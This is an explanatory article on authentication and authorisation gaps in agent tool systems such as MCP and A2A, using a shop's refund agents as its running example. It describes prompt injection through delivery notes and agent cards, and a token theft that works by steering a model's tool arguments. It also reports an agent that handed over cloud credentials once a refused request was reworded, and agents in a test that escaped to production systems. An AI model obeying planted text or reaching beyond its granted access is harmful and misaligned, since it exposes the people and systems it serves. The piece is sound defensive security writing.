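# Authentication and authorisation gaps in multi-agent tool systems

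## How agents and tool servers decide whom to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by calling tools that can, for example, query a database or issue a refund. In a multi-agent tool system, an orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents, which call tools that often run on other machines, inside programs called tool servers. Before acting on a call, the receiving program needs to establish who is making the request (authentication) and decide whether that party may do what the request asks (authorisation). A gap is any point where one of these checks is missing or verifies the wrong thing.

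The two checks come apart easily. A payments server can know for certain that a request comes from an agent whose job is looking up addresses, and still be wrong to pay out a refund on it. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has separate error codes for the two failures. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the access rules of the main standard for tool calls, a server replies with code 401 when the caller's credential is missing or invalid, and with 403 when the credential is good but does not cover the operation. (The official label of 401 is "Unauthorized", which has confused people for decades, since it reports a failure of authentication.)

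### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might run three agents and two tool servers. The orchestrator receives requests from support staff, a records agent looks up data on the customer-records server, and a refund agent issues refunds through the payments server. A support clerk asks for a refund on order 5120, which arrived broken. The order cost €80, and the clerk may approve refunds of up to €200.

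1. The clerk logs in to the support application, which passes the request to the orchestrator. The application must establish which clerk this is, because every later decision depends on it.
2. The orchestrator asks the records agent for the order. The records agent should check that the message really comes from the orchestrator, and that the orchestrator may ask for customer data.
3. The records agent calls a lookup tool on the customer-records server. The server should check the agent's identity, its right to read orders, and the clerk's right to see this customer.
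4. The orchestrator sends the order number and amount to the refund agent, which should check the sender and the sender's right to ask for refunds.
5. The refund agent calls the refund tool on the payments server. The server should check that the caller is the refund agent, that it may issue refunds, and that a clerk with a sufficient limit stands behind this one.
6. The payments server contacts the shop's card processor, an outside company, and logs in with the shop's own account. The card processor sees the shop and nothing behind it.

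*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical deployment as a user, a host application, one or more clients and servers, one or more authorisation servers, and the databases and outside services behind them. These often have different owners. If a clerk requests a refund, for example, it goes through even if nobody checks anything. A missing check causes no error message and no complaint from the clerk, so ordinary testing rarely finds it.

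*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a model (the trained weights), an agent (a model with its instructions and tools), a workload (one running process), and a delegate acting for a person or organisation. The payments server must identify both the calling agent and the clerk it acts for. The model's identity establishes neither, since both sub-agents run on the same model. Many companies could not supply this information. According to figures cited in the paper, 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that several programs use at once. Such a key shows only that the caller is some program with access to it.

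### What a token contains

The usual credential on the web is a token, which a service called the authorisation server issues and the caller attaches to each request. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. MCP's rules therefore have the client send the token in a header of every request and never in the web address, because addresses end up in logs and browser histories.

Some tokens are random strings, and the receiving server has to ask the issuer what they stand for. A signed token avoids the enquiry. It holds a short list of named fields, followed by a digital signature that the authorisation server computes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the fields since. Signing does not hide them, and whoever gets hold of an ordinary signed token can read it as well as use it. The refund agent's token might look like this:

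| Field | Name in the token | Value for the refund | Use at the payments server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The shop's authorisation server | Selects the public key for checking the signature |
| Subject | sub | The clerk's staff number | Identifies the person whose authority is in play |
| Audience | aud | The payments server | Must match the server's own identifier |
| Scope | scope | Issue refunds | Must cover the tool in the request |
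| Expiry | exp | 14:15 today | After this time the server refuses the token |

A server has to check a token's issuer and signature together. Anyone can generate a key and sign a token with it, so the server needs its own list of accepted issuers. A valid signature from an issuer not on that list gives the server no reason to trust the token.

People find the audience field, which names the service a token is for, the least obvious. Suppose the clerk also uses a lunch-ordering service that relies on the same authorisation server. The clerk's lunch token has a genuine issuer and subject, and does not expire for hours. If scopes have generic names such as "write" and the payments server doesn't check the audience field, whoever operates the lunch service can use the token the clerk sent there to issue refunds. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this reuse of tokens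 across services and forbids servers to accept tokens that were not issued for them.

### How a program gets a token

OAuth, the web standard that MCP adopts, lets the clerk grant the refund agent part of the clerk's authority without handing over a password. An agent with the clerk's password could do everything the clerk can do until somebody changed the password.

In MCP's version, the refund agent's software first calls the payments server without a token and gets a 401 response. The response points to a document that names the authorisation server to use, and it may also list the scopes the call needs. The software then opens the clerk's browser at the authorisation server, with a request that identifies the software, the scopes requested and the server where the token will be used. The clerk logs in there, so the password never passes through the agent, and a consent page shows what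 the software is requesting. Once the clerk approves, the authorisation server redirects the browser to an address belonging to the agent's software, with a one-time code. The software sends the code directly to the authorisation server in exchange for an access token, then repeats its original call with the token in the header. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can later exchange for a new access token without involving the clerk.

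The authorisation server sends a code through the browser instead of a token because other programs and web pages may see what passes through it. The code is less useful to them than a token because it works only once, and only for the client that began the sequence. The client has to register with the authorisation server beforehand, and a one-time secret ties the code to it. A client that uses several authorisation servers could also be tricked into sending one server's code to another. MCP's current rules therefore have the client record which issuer it chose at the start and compare that with any issuer name in the reply before it sends the code.

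The clerk consents once to a program and a list of scopes, and never sees the individual refunds that follow. Some programs run without a clerk. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight, for example, obtains a token with its own credentials, and the agent is that token's subject.

### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, covers the steps in the refund where an agent calls a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from the clients inside it, one for each server it connects to. A client asks a server for its list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input format for each. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion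 a month when the current version came out on 28 July 2026. That version has no sessions, so every request carries the protocol version and, normally, the client's name. The name is meant for debugging, and any program can call itself "refund agent". Proving the caller's identity requires a credential, but MCP makes authorisation optional.

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how the orchestrator hands work to a sub-agent. Google released it in April 2025, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates its first stable version to 12 March 2026. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills, its network address and the login methods it accepts. The caller sends a message, and the receiving agent usually opens a task with an identifier and reports progress on it, without revealing its tools, memory or plans. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving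 agent to authenticate every request. It leaves authorisation largely to whoever builds the agent, and lists the skill, the action, data policies and OAuth scopes as factors they may consider. An agent that lets every authenticated caller use every skill would still conform. Publishers can sign their cards, which protects them against tampering but does not establish whether the owner is an organisation the caller should send work to, as the second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out.

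How much checking a tool server needs depends first on where it runs. An MCP host can start a server on the user's own machine and exchange text with it through the operating system's standard input and output. Such a server typically has one client, the application that launched it, and takes any passwords or keys from its local environment. MCP's OAuth rules are not meant for it. A remote server listens on a network and typically has many clients. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the local server inside the same trust boundary as its host, whereas the remote server takes on all the security duties of a web application. If a developer writes a server for local use and then deploys it remotely, the code runs unchanged but no longer has the protection that came from running locally. A local server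 can also be exposed if it opens a network port, because other programs on the machine may be able to reach it, as sometimes can a malicious web page in the user's browser.

### Borrowed authority

A server can verify its callers correctly and still do damage on their behalf. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. According to EPFL's summary of the case, the compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

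The compiler had the right to access that file and the customer did not, but the compiler could not keep its own authority separate from the customer's. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Adding special access rules did not help much at Tymshare, where each new restriction broke some legitimate program. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that each identify a thing and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler the right to write to one file, rather than giving it only a name and leaving it to use its own authority.

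The payments server is in the same position as the compiler. Its account at the card processor can refund any order the shop has ever taken, and the caller supplies the order number. If the server doesn't check whether the caller is allowed to refund that order, the caller can use the server's authority to refund any order.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles that limit the harm. Least privilege means that each program gets only the permissions its job requires, so the records agent's token can read orders but not refund them. Complete mediation means that "all accesses must be verified", in the wording of the study notes *Protection of Information*, including repeat requests. Anyone can write a client that skips a check, so checks that protect the server have to run on the server or at a gateway in front of it.

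Language models add a new way to confuse a deputy. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read. The customer behind order 5120 could write in the delivery notes that support has already approved a €190 refund to a different card. The records agent fetches the note, the orchestrator's model reads it, and the refund agent receives a new amount and card. Ghumare describes another route, in which the descriptions in agent cards carry such instructions into the calling agent's prompt.

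### Three attackers

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) sort the known threats to agent protocols into authentication and access-control failures, tampering with the software supply chain, and disruption of operations. It is useful to distinguish the threats in the first group by how much access the attacker starts with.

An outsider can only send messages. Zhou and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can send any request to a public server, host malicious web pages and lure users into clicking prepared links, but cannot break encryption or take over the user's device. Against the shop, the outsider first tries the payments server without a token and, if that fails, tries to obtain one through the clerk. Sound authentication stops most of these attacks.

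Checking that a token is valid does little against a peer, meaning another agent or another customer of the same server, that has a valid token but limited rights. The records agent might call the refund tool. If the payments server also works for other shops, one shop might go after another's transactions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, so a server that needs memory between calls issues an identifier, such as a workflow number, which the caller passes back each time. A peer whose own workflow is 1041 can try 1042. Under MCP's security guidance, servers must never treat possession of such an identifier as authentication, and should store each one under the user ID from the verified token. Ghumare makes the same point about task identifiers in A2A, and adds that an agent should give the same reply for "no such task" and "not your task", because different replies let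 a caller find out which tasks exist.

The hardest attacker to shut out is a legitimate agent whose model is following planted text. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an attacker can abuse an agent's access to tools without changing the underlying model. When the hijacked refund agent requests €190, every check on the credential passes, because the token is genuine, current, issued for use at the payments server and valid for refunds, and the clerk named in the subject field really did log in. The remaining defences are narrow permissions and rules the model cannot override, such as limiting a refund to the price of the order and sending it only to the card that paid.

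### What a server should ask on every request

For the payments server, the checks come down to five questions.

1. Who is calling? The answer has to come from a credential the server has verified, never from a name in the message. With a bearer token, even a good answer means only that the caller holds the refund agent's token.
2. Was the token issued properly, and for this server? The server checks the signature against an issuer on its own list, then the audience against its own identifier. MCP also forbids it to pass on to another service a token that fails this test.
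3. Is the token still valid? Comparing the expiry time with the clock is easy. But if the shop dismisses the clerk at noon, a signed token that runs until 14:15 keeps working until then, unless the server also asks the authorisation server whether it has withdrawn the token.
4. Does it permit this action? The scope settles whether the caller may issue refunds at all. Whether it may refund €80 on order 5120 depends on the order and the clerk's limit, which the server has to look up. If only the scope is too narrow, an MCP server should name the missing scope along with its 403, and the client can go back to the clerk for consent.
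5. On whose behalf? The refund agent may be acting within its rights for a clerk who is exceeding theirs. If the token identifies the agent alone, the payments server cannot apply the clerk's €200 limit, and its log will show that the refund agent paid out the money and nothing about who asked for it.

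## Tool servers that ask for no credentials

A payments server that requires no credentials cannot identify who is calling it. Companies rarely choose this setup, but it can arise when they move a server written for local use onto a network.

Suppose a developer at the shop builds the customer-records server on a laptop, where only the AI application that launches it can reach it. The database password sits in a configuration file next to the code. A month later the records agent moves to a cloud machine and needs the same server, so the developer moves the server too and switches it to HTTP. The developer now has to choose which address the server listens on. A server listening on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network connection the machine has. The developer picks 0.0.0.0, and the records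 agent's calls go through. If the firewall lets in outside traffic, the server also accepts calls from anyone else.

A stranger then needs two requests, one for the list of tools and one to call the lookup tool with a customer's name. (Versions of MCP before July 2026 begin with a handshake, which need not involve a credential either.)

A malicious web page can reach a tool server that listens only on localhost through an attack called DNS rebinding. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then, moments later, to 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so a script on the page can send requests to the tool server and read the replies. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the current rules for network connections, therefore requires servers to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site a request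 comes from, and to refuse requests that name the wrong site. This check stops web pages but not an attacker's own program, which can leave the header out.

### What a stranger gets

Unlike an open web page, which shows visitors what its owner put there, an open tool server carries out operations for them, often with somebody's stored credentials. *MCP Security*, a study by the security company TrendAI, describes the worst arrangement, in which the server's configuration contains the password or key for the system behind it, the server listens on a public address, and every client that connects gets the same privileged access. With this setup, the shop's payments server would log in to the card processor for a stranger just as it does for the refund agent.

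Ordinary web APIs can have the same fault, but *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains why MCP makes it easier to exploit. An attacker who finds an unfamiliar API has to work out what it does unless its owner has published a description, whereas an MCP server lists all its tools as part of the protocol. Because all MCP servers use the same protocol, one program can also search the internet for them and use whatever it finds.

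Some servers go further and offer a single tool that is itself a language-model agent with command-line access. Only the model's judgement then keeps a stranger from running commands on the machine. One such agent refused when Wiz's researchers asked outright for its cloud credentials, but returned the credentials after they described the same step as a routine check of the machine's role.

Elsewhere, Wiz found a tool that gave out a named person's retirement-account balance, an issue tracker that held security cases and hard-coded credentials, and a reporting platform where an anonymous caller could run any query on every connected database. Many servers also listed tools for creating and deleting records. The researchers did not run them, so it is not known how many would have worked.

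Such calls leave little trace. The server connects to the database with its usual account, the database responds normally, and no log shows a failed login. TrendAI adds that the attacker's actions appear under the service account, which makes them hard to trace to a person.

### Optional in every revision

MCP's rules permit all of this. They use the standard terms of internet specifications, in which MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and OPTIONAL marks a free choice.

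The first release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, had no authorisation scheme for HTTP. The protocol's *Transports* (2024) required servers to check the Origin header, and recommended that they authenticate all connections and that local servers listen only on localhost. This suited how people used MCP at the time. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, they downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines. The current rules keep the requirement and both recommendations.

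The 26 March 2025 revision of MCP provided an optional way to authorise callers, based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In their survey of remote servers, Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for authentication over HTTP from that revision on, but it is mandatory only if a server's developer chooses to follow MCP's authorisation scheme. Every requirement in this table except the Origin check depends on the same choice.

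| Revision | New requirements for tool servers | New requirements for clients | New requirements for authorisation servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Check the Origin header | None on authorisation | None |
| 26 March 2025 | Validate tokens; answer 401 if a needed credential is missing | Send the token with every request; tie each one-time code to a secret (PKCE) | Implement OAuth 2.1 |
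| 18 June 2025 | Publish which authorisation server to use; reject tokens meant for other services | Name the target server when requesting a token | Publish their own addresses and features in a standard format |
| 25 November 2025 | No duty to ask for credentials | Support both standard formats for finding an authorisation server's details | Offer at least one of the two formats |
| 28 July 2026 | No duty to ask for credentials | Check any issuer name in the reply; never reuse one issuer's client credentials with another | None on credentials for tool calls |

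The June 2025 revision changed the rules for servers most. The March text allowed a tool server to issue its own tokens and had no explicit rule about which server a token was meant for. Under the June revision, tool servers receive tokens issued by an authorisation server and must reject any token issued for another recipient (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Clients must also name the server they want a token for, which the list of changes says is to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

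The two later revisions mostly concern clients. In November 2025 Model Context Protocol began to recommend that a client identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details. The same revision downgraded automatic registration with each new authorisation server from a recommendation to an option. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) then deprecated automatic registration.

Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, both in the revision of 28 July 2026 and in the text on the protocol's official site. Four revisions in a row have refined how a server should check tokens, but a developer whose server has never required tokens can ignore nearly all of those changes.

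### Counting the open servers

Several groups have searched the internet for MCP servers. Their totals differ widely, mainly because they counted different things.

Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers by running more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, requesting each server's tool list without a credential, and all 119 returned the list. The sample was unlikely to include servers that reject anonymous callers, because the search selected servers that had already answered a handshake from one.

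The best denominator comes from Zhou and colleagues, in May 2026. They searched Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, and had 28,715 candidates after merging entries with the same address and port. They then sent each candidate an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these and found one that was not really an MCP server. Of the 7,973:

- 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication.
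- 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, though every OAuth server the team could test in full had at least one flaw.

Even these figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. A server that rejects unauthenticated requests without an MCP reply might fail the handshake test and be left out of the count, which would inflate the open share. When the team looked closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers, it also set aside 387 as redundant, for example because several were copies of one deployment. If open servers are duplicated as often, the 3,233 addresses belong to far fewer owners. A smaller error lowers the open share, because 32 of the 1,118 servers classed as OAuth turned out to need no authentication.

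Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, began looking for MCP services on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* lists 12,520 services found at 8,758 addresses four days later. Several services can share a machine, and one address had 177. At least 11,379 of the services listed a tool. Censys read these lists but never called anything, so its data show what the servers advertise, not whether a stranger's call would succeed. The report also gives no matching count of servers that refused to answer, so the percentage of open servers can't be calculated from it.

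TrendAI found 492 servers with neither authentication nor encryption, offering 1,402 tools in total. Over 90% of these servers gave direct read access to the data behind them. This count, too, leaves out secured servers, so it doesn't show what share of all servers are open.

Wiz examined companies' cloud environments and found MCP in about 80% of them. Roughly one in six of those had at least one server that the internet could reach. Of the reachable servers, about 70% gave an anonymous caller their full tool list, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. Scans like Knostic's and Censys's stop at the tool list. Given the drop from 70% to 42%, some of the servers they count as exposed would probably reject an anonymous tool call.

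The scans also disagree about which version of MCP is in use. Censys found the March 2025 version on 89.4% of services, whereas Wiz found that nearly all the servers in its scan negotiated the original November 2024 version. Part of the difference probably comes from which version each scanner proposed. In versions of MCP with a handshake, a server normally agrees to the version the client proposes, as long as the server supports it. Wiz's result is therefore only weak evidence that these servers run software from before MCP had an authorisation scheme.

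These figures don't establish a trend, because they come from different search methods, units and definitions of "open". The increase in counts from 1,862 to 7,973 to 12,520 therefore can't be read as rapid growth in exposure, nor the drop in shares from 100% to 40.55% as rapid improvement. Censys's own total rose by more than two thirds in eight days, passing 21,000 by 6 May, and the company had warned that its numbers would rise as its scanners found more servers. Measuring a trend would require repeating one scan with the same probe and counting servers that refuse as well as servers that answer.

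### One customer database among the demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers they had found, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The 40.55% therefore measures missing authentication, and the share of servers that leak something important must be much lower.

One server in that selection belonged to a company's customer-management system. Its owners meant it for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers told the affected party and had the flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510. The case is almost identical to the shop's customer-records server, and probably nobody noticed the flaw for the same reason, which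 is that the company's own staff would have got the right answers from the server every day.

Other servers are open because their owners want them to be. Stack Overflow (2026) gives the example of Context7, whose remote servers supply documentation and cannot change anything, so users don't need to be identified. Wiz also accepts that anonymous access can be deliberate and harmless. Some servers that look alarming may be fakes. Censys found one that was labelled a production corporate server and offered what looked like API keys for 18 machines, but concluded that it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test.

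The objection applies more to the headline percentage than to individual servers, because a demonstration can still be dangerous if its tools are powerful. Censys found roughly 90 services with tools named "run_command", "execute_command" or similar. A test machine that runs a stranger's commands is useful to an attacker even if it holds no customer data, since it has computing power, a network position and perhaps cloud credentials. Another 1,056 services advertised direct database queries, and Censys says it can only hope that many of these are templates without a real database. The kinds of server the shop uses are rarer, with 43 services handling customer relations and nine processing payments.

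### Software that arrives open

A developer can also end up with an open server by following the instructions, or by installing a product whose login covers only part of it. Attackers have already exploited a partial login in nginx-ui, a web interface for managing the widely used web server nginx. Agents can manage nginx through it using MCP. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), nginx-ui received MCP traffic at two URLs. One required a login and also checked the caller's network address against a list of permitted addresses. The other checked only the list, which was empty by default, and the code treated an empty list as permitting every address. A stranger could therefore rewrite nginx's configuration and restart it, which is enough to take over the service.

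Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper describes the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. By that principle, an empty list of permitted addresses should have permitted nobody.

Rapid7 (2026) dates the patch to 15 March 2026 and the security advisory to 30 March. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, lists the flaw among those attackers were actively exploiting in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* reports that VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks separately, has also listed it. Because the discoverer and the official record give different versions as the fix, Rapid7 advised users to install the newest version, which was 2.3.6 at the time.

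PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, still included an older API server that ran agents' workflows for callers without a credential, according to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The code details in GCVE's *GHSA-6RMH-7XCM-CPXJ* (2026) show that the program set its authentication switch to "false", and that the function that checked callers approved everyone whenever the switch was off. Both sensitive operations called that function, so a developer skimming the code could easily have thought they were protected.

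The advisory came out on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. Sysdig, a security company that monitors how quickly attackers react to such news, recorded the first request aimed at the flaw at 17:40. According to the details it gave The Hacker News (2026), an automated scanner sent a single request, without a credential, to read the list of agents. Sysdig calls this exploitation, but the request shows only that somebody was looking for open PraisonAI servers within four hours, not that anyone ran an agent or took data.

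Fixing PraisonAI took more than one attempt. On 29 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47393* (2026) reported that, for developers who followed the documented quick start, the framework's deployment command started a server that listened on 0.0.0.0, required no credentials, and ran agents with access to the owner's API keys. Rapid7 notes that authentication was off by default until version 4.6.40 fixed this. In June, GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026) reported that version 4.6.48 still ran agents for anyone through a separate interface for queued jobs. GitLab's *GHSA-8ccj-p46r-jwqq* (2026) describes a setting that disabled authentication for calls to agents. The setting appeared in the software's error messages, so a developer in a hurry might well have copied it into a live system.

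Agents that receive tasks from other agents also need to authenticate requests. A2A requires this for every request, but in PraisonAI's documentation the endpoint's protection comes from a token that the developer passes in when creating it. One example reads the token from an environment variable. Code like this should not start if the variable is empty, because forgetting to set it is a common mistake.

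Even where a framework has good authentication, developers may not use it. TrendAI looked at a public collection of MCP servers, many built with the FastMCP library, and found that very few used the library's authentication.

### Refusing to start

There is a reasonable case for keeping credentials optional. A server that only its own host application can reach gains little from a login, and a server that offers only public documentation needs none. Optional credentials also let a developer try a tool in minutes without first setting up an authorisation server, which probably helped MCP spread. A stricter requirement in the specification would not secure servers by itself, because a server that violates it can still run and agents can still connect to it.

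The present rule treats a documentation server and a customer database on a public address the same way. A better rule would require a credential everywhere except on localhost, unless the operator has declared the tools public. Server software can enforce most of this at startup, whatever the specification requires.

Existing products partly address this problem. Pipekit's *Security & Transports* describes a command-line tool whose MCP server communicates only with the application that launched it, unless the user selects HTTP. Over HTTP, it listens on localhost by default and rejects any address that other machines could reach unless the operator adds the option "--allow-remote". This check would have caught the mistake made by the shop's developer, who changed an address without thinking about who else could use it. However, the option by itself adds no credential. An operator who needs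 remote access will use the option, perhaps copy it into every later deployment, and never see the warning again.

A stricter server would refuse to start on a public address until the operator had configured authentication. This makes setup less convenient, but the server can reduce the inconvenience by generating a random key at first launch and showing it to the operator. A single key keeps strangers out, but the server cannot use it to distinguish the refund agent from the records agent. The error message should explain how to set up a credential, whereas PraisonAI's explained how to run without one.

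A check at start-up can miss a server that listens only on localhost but receives outside traffic through another program on the same machine, such as a reverse proxy or a tunnel. The server starts normally because its listening address is local. Censys found what seems to have been a personal laptop offering a full command line through the network address of a VPN service, and it may have been exposed in this way. Requiring a credential on localhost too is safer for any server with access to something valuable.

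If a server has to stay public, Wiz recommends requiring authentication for tool calls, even if anyone can see the list of tools. Failing that, the owner can limit what the server can do. The shop could give its customer-records server a database account that can read only order status. A stranger could still look up whether order 5120 had shipped, but would not get the customer's name, address or phone number.

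## Tokens that last too long and allow too much

A payments server that requires an ordinary bearer token will also accept a stolen one, because it cannot distinguish the thief from the refund agent. How much a thief can do with a stolen token depends on choices the shop made before the theft: how long the token lasts, what it permits, which server it is for, and whether it works for anyone except the agent that received it.

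### How tokens get out

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal AI agents. Its parts use a token to log in to a central program, the gateway, and exchange messages through it. Some of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address as an argument, so anyone who could influence the model could choose where the software connected.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the resulting attack. The attacker gets the model to call such a tool with the address of the attacker's own machine, for instance by planting text in something the model reads. OpenClaw connects to that machine and sends its token in the opening exchange, so the attacker only has to answer. With the token, the attacker can log in to the real gateway as an operator, add programs to the list of approved commands, and run them on the owner's computer.

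OpenClaw's developers blocked the theft with a list of allowed addresses, so the software now connects only to a gateway on the same machine or a remote one the owner has configured. A separate fix closed the route to the list of approved commands. Suwansathit and colleagues worked from 470 security advisories and the code changes that fixed the flaws. Their account shows that the attack was possible, but not whether anyone carried it out.

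Users also expose tokens by pasting them into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a pasted key can spread to the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code that the model writes, and error messages. Deleting the original message removes only one copy, and any of the others can leak later through prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model.

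Their remedy is to keep the key hidden from the model. The model picks a connector by name, such as "GitHub", and a separate program called a vault adds the key to the request outside the agent's own environment. The vault adds the key only to requests sent to the address configured for that connector. OpenClaw adopted much the same rule.

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an economic-data service. They wrote down the result they expected from each of 16 probes before running it. The agent's code could call GitHub as a logged-in user without holding the key. It found no key in its 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key either, and OpenAI's API rejected a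 call because it carried no credential.

All 16 probes had the expected security result, but the FRED connector did not work because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED required it as a parameter in the web address. This was a modest test, run by the vault's own maker. It did not cover redirects or the theft of tokens during renewal, and it did not measure how often pasted keys leak in practice.

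By the team's own judgement, on a scale that runs up to 25, using a vault lowered the risk from a pasted key from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The second drop is small because a vault hides a key without narrowing what the key permits.

Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped from their isolated test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

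### Lifetime

If a thief is equally likely to steal a token at any moment before it expires, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is 12 hours for a 24-hour token and 5 minutes for a 10-minute token. A token that never expires works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it.

Both lifetimes are realistic. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) gives 24 hours as the default token lifetime in CORAL, another protocol for communication between agents. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit*, NVIDIA's documentation for a set of agent-building tools, recommends 5 to 15 minutes.

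Real thefts are less evenly spread. An attacker who intercepts a token as soon as the authorisation server issues it can use it for nearly the whole of L. An attacker who finds one in last week's log can't use it if it lasted ten minutes, but can if it has no expiry. Old copies are plentiful. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. That count doesn't show how many still worked, but they also cite earlier academic research that found many such secrets stayed valid long after publication.

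A program can still do a lot of damage in five minutes. If the payments server checks only the token, a script that issues one €200 refund every second can take €60,000 in five minutes and €8.64 million in 12 hours. A short lifetime makes the loss much smaller, but the shop would also want to limit the total that one token can refund.

### Withdrawing a token early

If the shop discovers the theft, it can revoke the token through its authorisation server. If the token is just a random string, this takes effect at once, because the payments server has to check the token with the authorisation server.

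The payments server can check a signed token without contacting the authorisation server. Revoking the token changes a record at the authorisation server but not the token itself, so the payments server keeps accepting the token until it expires. To prevent this, the payments server has to ask the authorisation server about each token or regularly download a list of revoked ones.

Suppose a thief steals a 24-hour token, and the shop notices and revokes it an hour later. If the shop's servers download the list every minute, the thief can use the token for at most 61 minutes, compared with an average of 12 hours if the servers never check. For a 10-minute token the list makes little difference, because the token will usually have expired before anyone notices the theft. The main argument for short lifetimes is that they limit the damage even if nobody detects the theft.

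Asking the authorisation server about every token makes each tool call slower, and calls fail whenever the server is down. In an emergency, the shop can replace the signing key instead. Once the servers stop accepting the old key, every token signed with it becomes invalid, including those of honest agents.

Another option is to change what the server allows without replacing the token. AGNTCY describes its own identity software as letting administrators list the tools each agent may call. The software checks this list when a call arrives, so a change can apply from the next call, regardless of when the token expires.

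### Scope

Developers may issue one token that covers everything so that no call fails for lack of permission. If the shop gives its refund agent a token that works for every tool on both servers, a thief who steals it can use all of those tools. A token limited to refunds would only let the thief issue refunds.

| What the thief tries | Token for every tool on both servers | Token for refunds only |
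|---|---|---|
| Copy customers' names and addresses | Works | The customer-records server refuses |
| Look up which orders are worth refunding | Works | The thief has to guess or find order numbers elsewhere |
| Use other payment tools, such as one that lists transactions | Works | The payments server refuses |
| Issue a refund | Works | Works |

The narrow token fully protects the customer database if the servers check its scope, but it protects the money much less. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, a thief who knows about order 5120 can try 5121. The payments server still has to check each refund against its order.

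A scope can look specific and still be broad. NVIDIA's documentation protects its example calculator agent with a single scope that permits a caller to run the agent. That is enough for a calculator, but if the shop copied the pattern for its records agent, one scope would let a caller read both a single order's delivery date and every customer's address.

### Audience

The audience check can stop the clerk's lunch token at the payments server only if the client specifies to the authorisation server where each token will be used. RFC 8707 defines an OAuth extension, called resource indicators, for sending this information. The client adds a "resource" field containing the payments server's address, both when it sends the clerk to log in and when it exchanges the one-time code for a token. The authorisation server then copies the address into the token's audience field.

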